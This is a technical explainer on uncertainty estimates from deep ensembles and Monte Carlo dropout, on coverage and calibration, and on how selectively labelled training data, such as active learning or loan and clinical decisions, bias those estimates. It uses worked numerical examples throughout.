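# Uncertainty from deep ensembles and dropout when training data were actively selected

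## How ensembles and dropout produce uncertainty, and how labelled data come to be selected

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) are two methods for attaching an uncertainty to a neural network's prediction. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the function reproduces a collection of labelled examples (inputs with recorded outcomes). A standard network returns one prediction for a new input, with no indication of how far off it may be. Both methods produce several predictions for the same input and calculate the variance of those predictions, called the spread, to measure how much they differ.

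Some prediction error comes from randomness in the outcome. For example, one borrower may repay a loan while another with an identical file defaults. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even if we knew the exact relation between input and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list more data, a better-specified model and a different learning algorithm among the ways to reduce it. Users of deep ensembles and dropout treat the spread of the predictions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

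### The two recipes

The deep ensemble goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. The recipe starts K networks of the same design from different random weights (the recommended default is K = 5) and trains each one separately on the whole data set, shuffled differently each time. For an outcome y that is a number, each network has two outputs: a predicted mean μ and a predicted noise variance v. Training minimises, over the labelled pairs,

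½ log v + (y − μ)² / 2v.

The first term penalises a large predicted variance and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that variance, so the network learns how noisy the outcome is without noise labels. At prediction time, the user averages the K distributions with equal weight. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that networks that learned both the mean and the noise captured the uncertainty better than the variance among five networks that learned only the mean.

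Networks trained on identical data disagree because many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random start. The fits have to be similar close to the labelled points but are less constrained elsewhere. An older way to create variety is to train each ensemble member on a resample of the data, but this made results worse in the original experiments because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the now common practice of using one architecture for all members and varying only their starting weights and the order of the training examples.

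The word "ensemble" also covers other constructions, whose disagreement means something else. In medical image segmentation, practitioners often reuse the networks from cross-validation, each trained on a different subset of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) shows that these are no substitute for a deep ensemble, because their disagreement mixes epistemic uncertainty with sensitivity to which examples each network received. Deep ensembles segmented about as well, with better calibration and better detection of failures. A deep ensemble mostly measures the randomness of training. In experiments that separated the effect of random starts from the effect of resampling the data, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensemble disagreement and the random-start component had similar magnitudes and a correlation of about 0.95. Judging an ensemble's uncertainty estimate therefore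 requires knowing how its members were made to differ.

MC dropout needs only one network. Dropout itself is an older training device that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, published at a conference in 2016, proposed leaving it on. The user feeds the same input through the network T times, with a fresh random set of units switched off each time, and averages the T results. The predictive variance is the variance of the T passes plus a noise term 1/τ, where

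τ = p l² / 2Nλ.

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l a length scale reflecting how quickly the user expects the function to vary, N the number of training examples and λ the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In this original form the noise term is the same for every input. A dropout network can also have a second output that estimates the noise, as ensemble members do.

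Gal and Ghahramani justified the procedure by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution over the weights using the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were sceptical because a sensible approximation to a Bayesian posterior has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. The choice of rate also matters in practice because it helps determine the spread. If the rate is too low, the spread collapses, and if it is too high, the predictions degrade.

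One remedy is to learn the dropout rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) does this for a network that predicts how a steel bumper beam deforms in an impact. All 25 dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. Fifty passes through this network replaced an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Training took about 2.6 hours on a free graphics processor, compared with about ten hours for the ensemble on a faster one.

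### Splitting the total into noise and disagreement

Both recipes leave the user with several predictive distributions for one input. For ensemble members with means μₖ and noise variances vₖ, and with m for the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

(1/K) Σ (vₖ + μₖ²) − m².

Rearranging the terms gives

total variance = (1/K) Σ vₖ + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − m)².

The first part is the average predicted noise, the aleatoric estimate. The second is the variance of the predicted means, or spread. This decomposition follows from the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used it to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. For MC dropout, the T passes replace the K members.

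Suppose five ensemble members predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8, each with a noise variance of 0.25. The average is 2.0. The squared deviations sum to 0.10, and dividing by five gives a spread of 0.02. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27, so the standard deviation is about 0.52. A normal distribution has 90% of its mass within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the 90% interval is 2.0 ± 0.85, or 1.15 to 2.85.

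The spread contributes very little here. If the five members agreed perfectly, the interval would still be ± 0.82. An interval built from the spread alone would be only ± 0.23, and it would describe uncertainty about the average outcome at this input rather than the outcome of a single case. The two are the same when the outcome has no noise, as with a simulation that returns the same answer every time, so Chavare's bands for the bumper beam use the spread alone.

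For classification, where the network returns a probability for each class, entropy takes the place of variance. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the classes: zero when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. The decomposition reads

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information.

Mutual information measures how much a member's identity reveals about its prediction, and it is used here as the measure of spread among the members' predictions. If every member gives two classes 50% each, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and so does each member's prediction. The mutual information is therefore zero, because the members agree that the two classes are equally likely. If half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the average prediction is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69,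 but each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) shows how to compute mutual information from T dropout passes by subtracting the average of the T entropies from the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the variance and entropy formulas are instances of one generalised law of total variance, so the choice between them depends mainly on the outcome's type. However, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and evidence that common estimators of it perform close to chance when the outcome is noisy. It favours decomposing variance separately for each class.

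An experiment by Depeweg and colleagues shows why it is useful to separate epistemic uncertainty from the total. They drew 750 inputs from three clusters, with few points in between, and made the noise vary along the input range. Epistemic uncertainty was high exactly where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not reveal those places because noise dominated it. In a second, simulated system, epistemic uncertainty peaked where the system's behaviour was harder to learn, away from the area with the fewest data, so it depends on more than the number of nearby examples.

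The two methods can also give very different spreads for the same problem. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, trained both on Californian house prices, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The deep ensemble and MC dropout gave similar noise estimates, 0.010 and 0.011, but their spreads were 0.001 and 0.013. The spread therefore depends on the method as well as the data. Jiménez and colleagues show that a systematic error in the predicted mean inflates the noise term and does not enter the spread, so the two terms do not measure exactly what their names suggest.

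### Coverage and calibration error

Whether an interval is any good is a question for data. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, so 90% intervals should have a coverage of about 90%. Calibration error extends the comparison to many confidence levels at once. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, choose levels p₁ to pₘ and find, for each level pⱼ, the observed share qⱼ of outcomes at or below the value that the model gives as its pⱼ quantile. They then add up the squared gaps:

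calibration error = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²,

with weights wⱼ that are usually all 1. Blørstad and colleagues take the square root of the average squared gap between stated and observed coverage. For classifiers they sort predictions into 15 bins by stated confidence and average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of cases. These scores are on different scales, and a figure from one paper means little beside a figure from another unless both use the same formula.

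Intervals are too narrow when outcomes fall outside them more often than their stated level allows. For example, Chavare's ten-network ensemble aimed for 95% coverage and reached 42.2%. Intervals can also be needlessly wide, covering more outcomes than the stated level requires. Howe's *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a housing experiment in which the nominal 90% intervals of a Gaussian process, a different kind of model, covered 98.0% of outcomes in regions with plenty of data.

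In one held-out simulation from the crash study, nine of the ten networks in the ensemble agreed almost perfectly, but their band, which averaged 2.4 mm wide, contained the true displacement at only 5% of the time steps. The learned-rate dropout network had larger errors (4.50% on average, against 2.89% for the ensemble), but its bands averaged 13.75 mm wide and contained the truth at every time step. Chavare calls the dropout bands conservative and well calibrated. The test covered only five simulations and one point on the beam, and successive time steps of one crash are far from independent, so the data are too limited to distinguish 95% coverage from 100%, though they are enough to show that 42.2% is too low. A biased choice of training cases did not cause the low coverage, since the 90 designs came from a scheme that spaces them evenly over the range of plate thicknesses.

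High coverage alone is a poor goal because very wide intervals can achieve it. Good calibration is not enough either. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a forecast that ignores the input and always returns the overall distribution of outcomes, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. They therefore also measure sharpness, the average variance of the predictions, where smaller is better.

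Average coverage over a whole population can hide poor coverage in part of it. If 90% of cases lie in a well-sampled region where intervals cover 93% of outcomes, and the other 10% lie in a region where they cover 63%, overall coverage is 90%. Simulations in *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package for prediction intervals, show the same pattern across four regions of the United States. Every method came close to the nominal level overall, but the standard methods deviated from it within regions.

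The groups whose outcomes are covered too rarely may be those with most at stake. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) forecasts the volumes of brain structures in a study of cognitive decline. Prediction bands set for the whole population covered too few outcomes among Black and Asian participants, patients with mild cognitive impairment, and people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Computing coverage and calibration error separately within each region of interest solves the measurement problem, but it requires labelled outcomes in every region, and selection has often removed them.

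### How cases come to have labels

The deep-ensemble method assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from one distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues make the same assumption when they guarantee that their method can correct a miscalibrated model. In practice, a person or process usually selects which cases to label, often to keep labelling costs down.

Active learning makes that decision by algorithm. Labels can be expensive: Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite a commercial price of $6.40 for accurately outlining the contents of a single image. The usual pool-based version begins with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and runs as a loop:

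1. Train the model on the cases labelled so far.
2. Score every case left in the pool with an acquisition rule, for instance the spread of an ensemble.
3. Send the case or batch with the highest scores to the "oracle", the field's word for whoever or whatever supplies the outcome, such as a physician or a simulation.
4. Add the new labels to the training set and return to the first step, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

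*Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026), for example, uses a deep ensemble to choose which simulations to run. Stream finishing smooths a part by holding it in a flow of abrasive grains, and the wear depends on the part's orientation. The work began with simulations of 52 widely spaced orientations. After each round of training, the ensemble scored all remaining orientations, and the ten most uncertain were simulated. The fifth and final model was trained on 92 simulations, about 13% of the feasible set. A further 14 orientations, spread over the whole range, were kept out of training for validation. Separate validation data were important because the 40 orientations added in the loop were selected for high disagreement within the ensemble, so error rates on them would be a poor guide to the error on a typical orientation.

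Active selection can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the best rule that Gal and colleagues tried brought the error down to 5% with 295 labelled images, where random choice needed 835. But the labelled set no longer resembles the population. Training minimises the average loss (the penalty for errors) over the labelled cases. If those cases are a random sample, this average is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the population. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that under active selection the estimate is in general biased, so training optimises the wrong target. They also find that this bias can help neural networks trained on few labels. Active learning does at least leave a record of the selection rule and the candidate inputs.

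Institutions also select which cases get labelled, usually without thinking of it as sampling. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. A hospital has test results only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. An engineering team runs the simulations that an expert thought worth running, perhaps in a range where the design was already known to behave well. The model will be used on a wider target population, such as all applicants, all patients or all feasible designs. Parts of that population are selected-against regions, where a case had little chance of being labelled. The harm depends heavily on whether the selection used only information the model also has, or also used something unrecorded, such as a loan officer's impression of the applicant.

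In practice, a 90% interval from either method should contain 90% of the outcomes in the target population, including its selected-against regions. The calculation of the interval 2.0 ± 0.85 used five predicted means and a noise variance, with no term for how the training cases were chosen. Howe tested coverage on simulated data in which the chance of a label fell from about 95% to about 5% across the input range. When an unrecorded factor strongly linked selection to the outcome, a deep ensemble's nominal 90% intervals covered 64.4% of outcomes in the selected-against region. When there was no such link, the intervals maintained their coverage there despite the scarcity of labels.

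## Finding out how the labels were selected

The first step is to find out how the labelled cases were selected. Scarce labels need a different remedy from selection that depended on an unrecorded factor, and some kinds of selection cannot be corrected from the data.

Write s = 1 for a case that has a label and s = 0 for one that does not. Every case in the target population has inputs x and an outcome y, whether or not anyone observed the outcome. For a refused loan applicant, y is what would have happened if the bank had lent. A network trained on the labelled cases learns p(y | x, s=1), the distribution of outcomes among labelled cases with inputs x. Its user wants p(y | x), the distribution among all cases with those inputs. Bayes' rule connects the two:

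p(y | x, s=1) = p(y | x) × P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1 | x).

They are equal when the fraction is 1 for every outcome, meaning that among cases with the same recorded inputs, the chance of having a label does not vary with the outcome.

### Three kinds of selection

Suppose a clinic tests every patient over 60 and a tenth of its younger patients, chosen by lottery, and the model receives each patient's age. This is selection on observables with every region sampled. The tested patients are older than the population, but the tested 40-year-olds are a random sample of all the 40-year-olds, and the same holds at every other age, so p(y | x, s=1) equals p(y | x) at every x. Statisticians call such labels missing at random, even though the clinic's testing is far from random overall. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the term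 as P(s | x, y) = P(s | x). The result is covariate shift, in which the inputs have a different distribution but the relation of outcome to input is the same. With enough labels, a flexible model can learn that relation everywhere. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows similarly that the data determine the best achievable trade-offs between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness if labels are missing at random and "strict overlap" holds, meaning that the chance of a label stays above some fixed positive number at every x.

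Suppose the clinic never tests anyone under 30. Selection is still on observables, but P(s=1 | x) = 0 for these patients, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and p(y | x, s=1) is undefined for them. At all other ages it still equals p(y | x). A prediction for a 25-year-old is an extrapolation, which depends on the network's design as much as on the data.

Threshold rules create such gaps by construction. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker who scores each person and observes the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. One example uses the score θx and a threshold of zero, so if θ is positive, nobody with a negative x receives a label. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in medicine, where developers test diagnosis systems on past clinical labels. They cannot measure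 accuracy on patients whom doctors never screened, and a system trained without examples of those patients' illnesses may keep missing them. Reweighting helps somewhat where the labelled and target populations overlap, but Mittal and colleagues note that they often do not. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova) argues that standard adjustments for selection bias often fail on labels left by past human decisions, even when no unrecorded factor is involved.

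In the remaining case, selection on unobservables, P(s | x, y) differs from P(s | x). The labels are "missing not at random", and p(y | x, s=1) differs from p(y | x) even where labels are plentiful. Mai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts university students' achievement from their school grades and test scores, when the university has no achievement values for students who have not declared a major. If undeclared students do worse than declared students with the same scores, the model's predictions for the whole student body will be too high. An unrecorded influence on labelling causes this bias only if it also carries information about the outcome beyond what x provides. A clerk who accidentally loses a tenth of the files, for example, affects which cases have labels, but the loss is unrelated to the outcome.

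### A loan officer with side-information

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical recorded files, but half would repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, so the overall expected repayment rate is 0.7. The loan officer meets the applicants and can partly tell the two groups apart.

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Share granted a loan | Loans | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
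| Stronger | 50 | 0.9 | 80% | 40 | 36 |
| Weaker | 50 | 0.5 | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 0.7 | 50% | 50 | 41 |

The bank observes 41 repayments on 50 loans, a rate of 0.82. The 50 refused applicants would have repaid at a rate of 0.58, but the bank has no record of this.

More data make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. After 100 loans at this x, a 90% interval for the repayment rate is about 0.82 ± 0.06, and after 10,000 loans it is about 0.82 ± 0.006. Neither interval contains the true rate, 0.7. The members of an ensemble trained on these loans would also converge on 0.82. The noise estimate is wrong too. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the model learns a variance of 0.15 when the true variance is 0.21.

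Importance weighting does not help here. It weights each loan by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is 50% at this x, so every loan here gets a weight of 2 and the weighted rate is still 82 out of 100. Howe states that when selection depends on unrecorded factors that affect the outcome, reweighting the selected sample cannot recover the population relation, even if the analyst knows the exact chances of selection.

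Suppose instead that the officer had recorded each applicant's group. This would have turned selection on unobservables into selection on observables. The weights would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the stronger group and 1/0.2 = 5 for the weaker one. The weighted repayments would be 36 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 70, out of a weighted total of 100 loans, which gives the correct rate of 0.7.

### The selective labels problem

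*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave the name "selective labels" to cases where the decisions a model is supposed to improve also determine which outcomes are observed. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know how an algorithm would compare with its loan officers. The company had recorded what happened to loans that the officers made and the algorithm would have refused, but it had no repayment records for applicants whom the officers refused and the algorithm would have accepted. An analyst could not safely fill in the missing outcomes from similar applicants,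 because officers may act on "intangibles" that nobody writes down.

Without further assumptions, the records give only a range for how much better or worse the algorithm is. In the simplest version that D'Amour works through, with one group of officers and no recorded inputs, the width of this range is

(1 + ℓ) × (share of applicants whom the officers refused and the algorithm would accept),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, relative to a cost of 1 for lending to someone who defaults. If the share is 10% and the two mistakes cost the same, the range is 0.2 wide, or 20 mistakes per 100 applicants. At one end all the disputed applicants would have defaulted, so the officers were right about each of them, and at the other end all would have repaid. Collecting more records of the same type does not narrow it.

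In medicine, label selection can be circular. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. Those decisions rest on the same prognostic judgements that the model is meant to support, and perhaps on unmeasured bedside factors. The study therefore separates patients with certain outcomes from those with uncertain ones, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the uncertain group. These guesses are imperfect, but the alternative is to evaluate the model only on patients whose outcomes are certain because of earlier treatment decisions.

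### MacKay's argument for ignoring selection

One can reasonably argue that selection by an algorithm needs no correction. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, studied how a Bayesian learner should choose its next measurement. According to Farquhar and colleagues, MacKay noted the bias from selective sampling but dismissed it by appeal to the likelihood principle.

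The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, seen as a function of the unknown parameters. According to the likelihood principle, inference should depend on the data only through this function. Suppose a coin gives nine heads and three tails. The experimenter may have planned to toss it twelve times or to stop at the third tail. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ either way, where θ is the chance of heads, so the conclusions about the coin should be the same. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown parameters.

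Active learning seems to satisfy this condition. Let θ now stand for the weights of the model, and let q be the acquisition rule. The probability of the labelled sequence is the product, over the labelled cases, of

q(xₘ | earlier data) × p(yₘ | xₘ, θ).

The rule q uses the unlabelled pool and the labels collected so far, both of which the analyst has. Because q does not contain θ, it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior. The posterior is then the same as if the inputs had been fixed in advance. *The Bayesian Way* counts maximum likelihood among the methods that respect the principle. The members of a deep ensemble minimise a negative log-likelihood, so the argument would extend to them.

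The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some setting of θ reproduces the true relation. Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only draw straight lines. The best fit to a random sample is y = x − 1/6. The best fit to labels collected half at x = 0 and half at x = 1 is y = x, whose average squared error over the population is six times as large. The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, and selection used only x. Yet a Bayesian who ignores the selection becomes ever more certain of y = x as labels accumulate, including at x = 0.5, where that line predicts 0.5 and the truth is 0.25. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) states more generally that the posterior becomes unreliable or biased under misspecification, when the model class cannot reproduce the true output. MacKay concedes in the 1992 abstract that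 the selection criteria all assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness". A deep network can fit a parabola, so it is less exposed to this particular failure than a straight line, but its assumed noise distribution may still be wrong.

The cancellation also requires the analyst to have all the information used in the choice. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, shows why with two cases. In the first, a laboratory measures ten treatments 20 times each and reports the treatment with the highest average. A Bayesian with a standard fixed prior does not adjust for the selection, because the prior already amounts to knowledge of thousands of other treatments and the other nine add nothing to it. In the second, the laboratory measures one treatment 200 times, splits the results at random into ten batches of 20, and reports only the highest batch average.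 The Bayesian must now adjust for the selection, because the nine unreported batches concern the same treatment. If the measurements are normally distributed, the reported average will be too high, on average, by about a third of the standard deviation of a single measurement.

Even the first case requires care in choosing the prior. In a reply posted below Senn's essay, the statistician Philip Dawid warned that selecting what to estimate after seeing the data can greatly increase the influence of the prior, and that a conventional prior may then give conclusions nobody should believe. Senn suggests a prior with a further level of uncertainty, which makes the other nine treatments informative.

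The loan data resemble the 200 measurements of one treatment, because the refusals contain information about repayment that the accepted loans lack. KIPAC's *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, course notes from an astrophysics institute, likewise explains that missing data do not in themselves prevent Bayesian inference, but that the analysis has to account for the selection process if the remaining data are unrepresentative. For the loans, the likelihood has to include the officer's decisions and the refused applicants, as in the Heckman model from econometrics. MacKay's argument therefore holds when the analyst has the acquisition rule's inputs and the model can fit the truth, but it does not justify ignoring how an institution chose its cases.

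### How algorithmic selection goes wrong

A purely algorithmic acquisition rule is normally selection on observables because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it depends on the available data and the cases already chosen, but not on the labels of cases yet to be sampled. Two candidates with the same x therefore get the same score, whatever their outcomes would be. A rule that always takes the highest score may still leave whole regions unsampled. This is a problem for the unbiased risk estimators that Farquhar and colleagues propose, which require every candidate to have some chance of selection.

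The rule only chooses which labels to request, and annotators may select further by returning only some of them. Suppose that 30 of 100 scans the model cannot distinguish show a tumour. The annotators also have the patients' notes, and they skip cases they find ambiguous. They label 95% of the healthy scans but only 60% of those with tumours. The labelled set then contains 18 tumours and about 66 healthy scans, so the observed tumour rate is 21% instead of 30%. If the annotators had only the model's input x, skipping would depend on x alone, which would leave fewer labels in the hard regions but would not bias the rate.

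Failed experiments need the same care. A chemist may be unable to analyse a reaction that yields too little product. If unrecorded impurities cause some of the low yields, the successful reactions will have higher yields than the full set of reactions with the same recorded settings, so selection is on unobservables. A deterministic computer simulation always returns the same output for the same inputs, so if it crashes whenever the deformation is extreme, the crash is a function of x. The completed runs are correct at their own inputs, and the crashes leave a region without labels. Treating failures as ordinary gaps in the data is therefore reasonable for a deterministic simulator but risky in a laboratory.

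Selection on observables can also become selection on unobservables if someone deletes a column after the labels are collected. For example, a lender might use age to choose which cases to follow up and then remove age from the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues note that some rules on AI restrict the use of legally protected attributes as model inputs. If the deleted attribute helps predict the outcome even given the remaining inputs, the model has the same problem as the bank that never recorded the officer's groups. Where the law permits, the lender can restore the correct average by using the column to calculate weights while withholding it from the model.

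The pool may also have been selected before the algorithm was applied. If it contains only patients whom doctors chose to scan, even a perfectly documented acquisition rule describes only selection from the pool and leaves out how the doctors chose those patients from the population.

### Questions to ask of a data set

Anyone who has to judge a data set can start with these questions:

1. What is the target population, and are inputs available for its unlabelled cases?
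2. Does every region of that population have some labelled cases?
3. Who or what chose the cases, and what information did they have?
4. Which requested labels never arrived, and why?
5. Does the model receive every input that influenced the choice?
6. Did anything unrecorded affect both the choice and the outcome?

An analyst who has the inputs of the unlabelled cases can check whether every region has labels by training a classifier to predict s from x and looking for places where the estimated chance of a label is close to zero. Small samples limit this check. If none of 300 cases in a region has a label, the chance of a label there could still be as high as about 1%. Regions without labels can also be hard to find when there are many input variables.

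The history of how the labels were selected has to come from documents and interviews. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents the STANDING Together recommendations on documenting health data, which include describing who decided on the labels and how they produced them, with a warning where individuals had discretion. Those recommendations concern bias in the labels themselves, but the same record is useful for judging selection. It should also list skipped items, failed runs and deleted columns.

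We cannot tell from the labelled and unlabelled cases alone whether unrecorded factors mattered. They show how often cases at x are labelled and what the outcomes of the labelled ones were, but not the outcomes of the others. In the loan example, the bank's records would look the same whether the refused applicants would have repaid at a rate of 0.82, in which case the officer's impressions were worthless, or at 0.58. A good fit on held-out loans does not help either, because the same officer approved those loans.

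Evidence of selection on unobservables has to come from outside the usual selection, for instance from a few loans granted at random. Comparing decision-makers can also help. Suppose a more lenient officer grants loans to 95% of the stronger group and 65% of the weaker one, and that officer's borrowers repay at a rate of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the stricter colleague's. If applicants were assigned to officers at random, a gap like this at the same x is a sign of such selection.

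Without such evidence, the analyst can still report how much the answer depends on the assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating a limit on the difference in average outcomes between selected and unselected cases with the same inputs, and reporting the resulting range. With no limit, the repayment rate at this x could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.91, because half the applicants have unknown outcomes. If the bank's experience supports assuming that refused applicants would repay at a rate 0 to 30 percentage points lower than accepted ones, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 0.82.

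## What the spread of an ensemble or of dropout can detect on a shifted population

The spread rises for some kinds of error that selection causes, but not for others. If every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake, the networks agree and the spread is small.

### Noise, bias and variance

Let f be the true average outcome at some input x, and σ² the variance of the noise around it. Training a network on a data set D with a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, gives a prediction g at x. Suppose we could repeat this many times with a new data set and a new seed each time. The average squared error on new cases at x would be

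σ² + (ḡ − f)² + Var(g),

where ḡ is the average prediction over all the repetitions. Here σ² is the noise, ḡ − f is the bias and Var(g) is the variance.

A network too small to represent the true relation is biased, and a large network trained on few cases may be too. Regularisation, which includes weight decay, dropout during training and early stopping, keeps a network from fitting accidental features of a small data set. Jiménez and colleagues point out that it does this by lowering the variance and raising the bias. Predictions then differ less between training runs, so the spread falls even if the total error does not.

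The variance has two parts of its own:

Var(g) = average over data sets of (variance across seeds) + variance across data sets of (average over seeds).

Jiménez and colleagues call these parts procedural uncertainty and data uncertainty. A deep ensemble keeps the data set fixed and changes only the seed, so its spread estimates procedural uncertainty. It does not measure the bias or how the predictions would have changed if the labelling budget had been spent on a different sample of cases. MC dropout keeps both the data set and the seed fixed, so its spread matches neither part exactly.

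Users of an ensemble normally rely on the average of its K members, and averaging divides the procedural variance by K. With ten members, averaging removes nine-tenths of the variance that the spread measures. Most of the remaining reducible error comes from bias and from the particular data set. The spread is a useful warning only if it tends to be large where those errors are large.

Some theory supports this hope when the data are a random sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that an estimate of mutual information from retraining on randomly reweighted data approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. In the paper's experiments, the random seed accounted for most of this estimate, which helps explain why ensembles often work well. The proof assumes that the training cases are independent draws from the population and that some setting of the network's weights reproduces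 the true relation. Selection breaks the first assumption and makes violations of the second more harmful. Reweighting also cannot add cases that selection left out.

Omitting the bias can make an interval cover far fewer outcomes than its nominal level. Suppose that in a thinly labelled region an ensemble's average prediction is too high by 0.8. The members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which the networks estimate correctly. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so the nominal 90% interval is the prediction ± 1.645 × √0.26, or ± 0.84. It runs from 0.04 below the true average outcome to 1.64 above it. If the noise is normal, about 53% of outcomes fall inside.

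With a bias of 0.4, the coverage would be about 80%, and with no bias it would be about 91%. Training more members would not help, because they would share the error and the spread would settle at the same 0.1. To reach 90% coverage through the spread alone, the members' predictions would need a standard deviation of about 0.72.

### Members that agree on the wrong curve

Jiménez and colleagues constructed a regression problem with this kind of error. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

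y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴.

Below x = 0.4, the data have very little noise, but the curve completes more than seven oscillations. Above 0.4, the curve slopes gently and the data are much noisier. Only about 18% of inputs fall below 0.4, so the difficult region is also thinly sampled. A good method would give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty below 0.4.

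The deep ensemble did the reverse. Its networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, drew similar smooth curves through the oscillations, with data points above and below. The training loss falls when a network predicts more noise wherever its errors are large, whatever their cause. The expected noise estimate is therefore

(g − f)² + σ²,

which equals the true noise only if the prediction is correct. In the oscillating region the ensemble's noise estimate was far too high and its spread was low. A user would conclude that the outcomes there are inherently unpredictable and that further labels would be wasted, although more labels and a better fit are exactly what the region needs.

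This confusion does improve the interval's coverage somewhat where labels are plentiful. In the worked example, networks trained on many cases from the region would learn a noise variance of about 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. The 90% interval would widen to about ± 1.56 and cover about 94% of outcomes, but only because the networks had counted their own error as noise. Where selection has removed the labels, the networks have no errors from which to learn the larger variance, so their noise estimate is extrapolated from other regions.

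To find out how much the spread missed, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new data sets and trained ten networks on each, varying both the data and the seed. The table gives averages over the test inputs, with variances converted to standard deviations to make them comparable with the bias.

| | 100 training cases | 500 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Variation across data sets and seeds | 0.20 | 0.11 |
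| Deep ensemble: spread | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Deep ensemble: bias | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| MC dropout: spread | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MC dropout: bias | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Both spreads were smaller than either the bias or the full variation. The ensemble's spread shrank with more data, but in the oscillating region its members' predictions still clustered around a wrong curve. Some other methods gave spreads that were too large. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior, gave a spread of 1.46 with 100 cases, about seven times the full variation.

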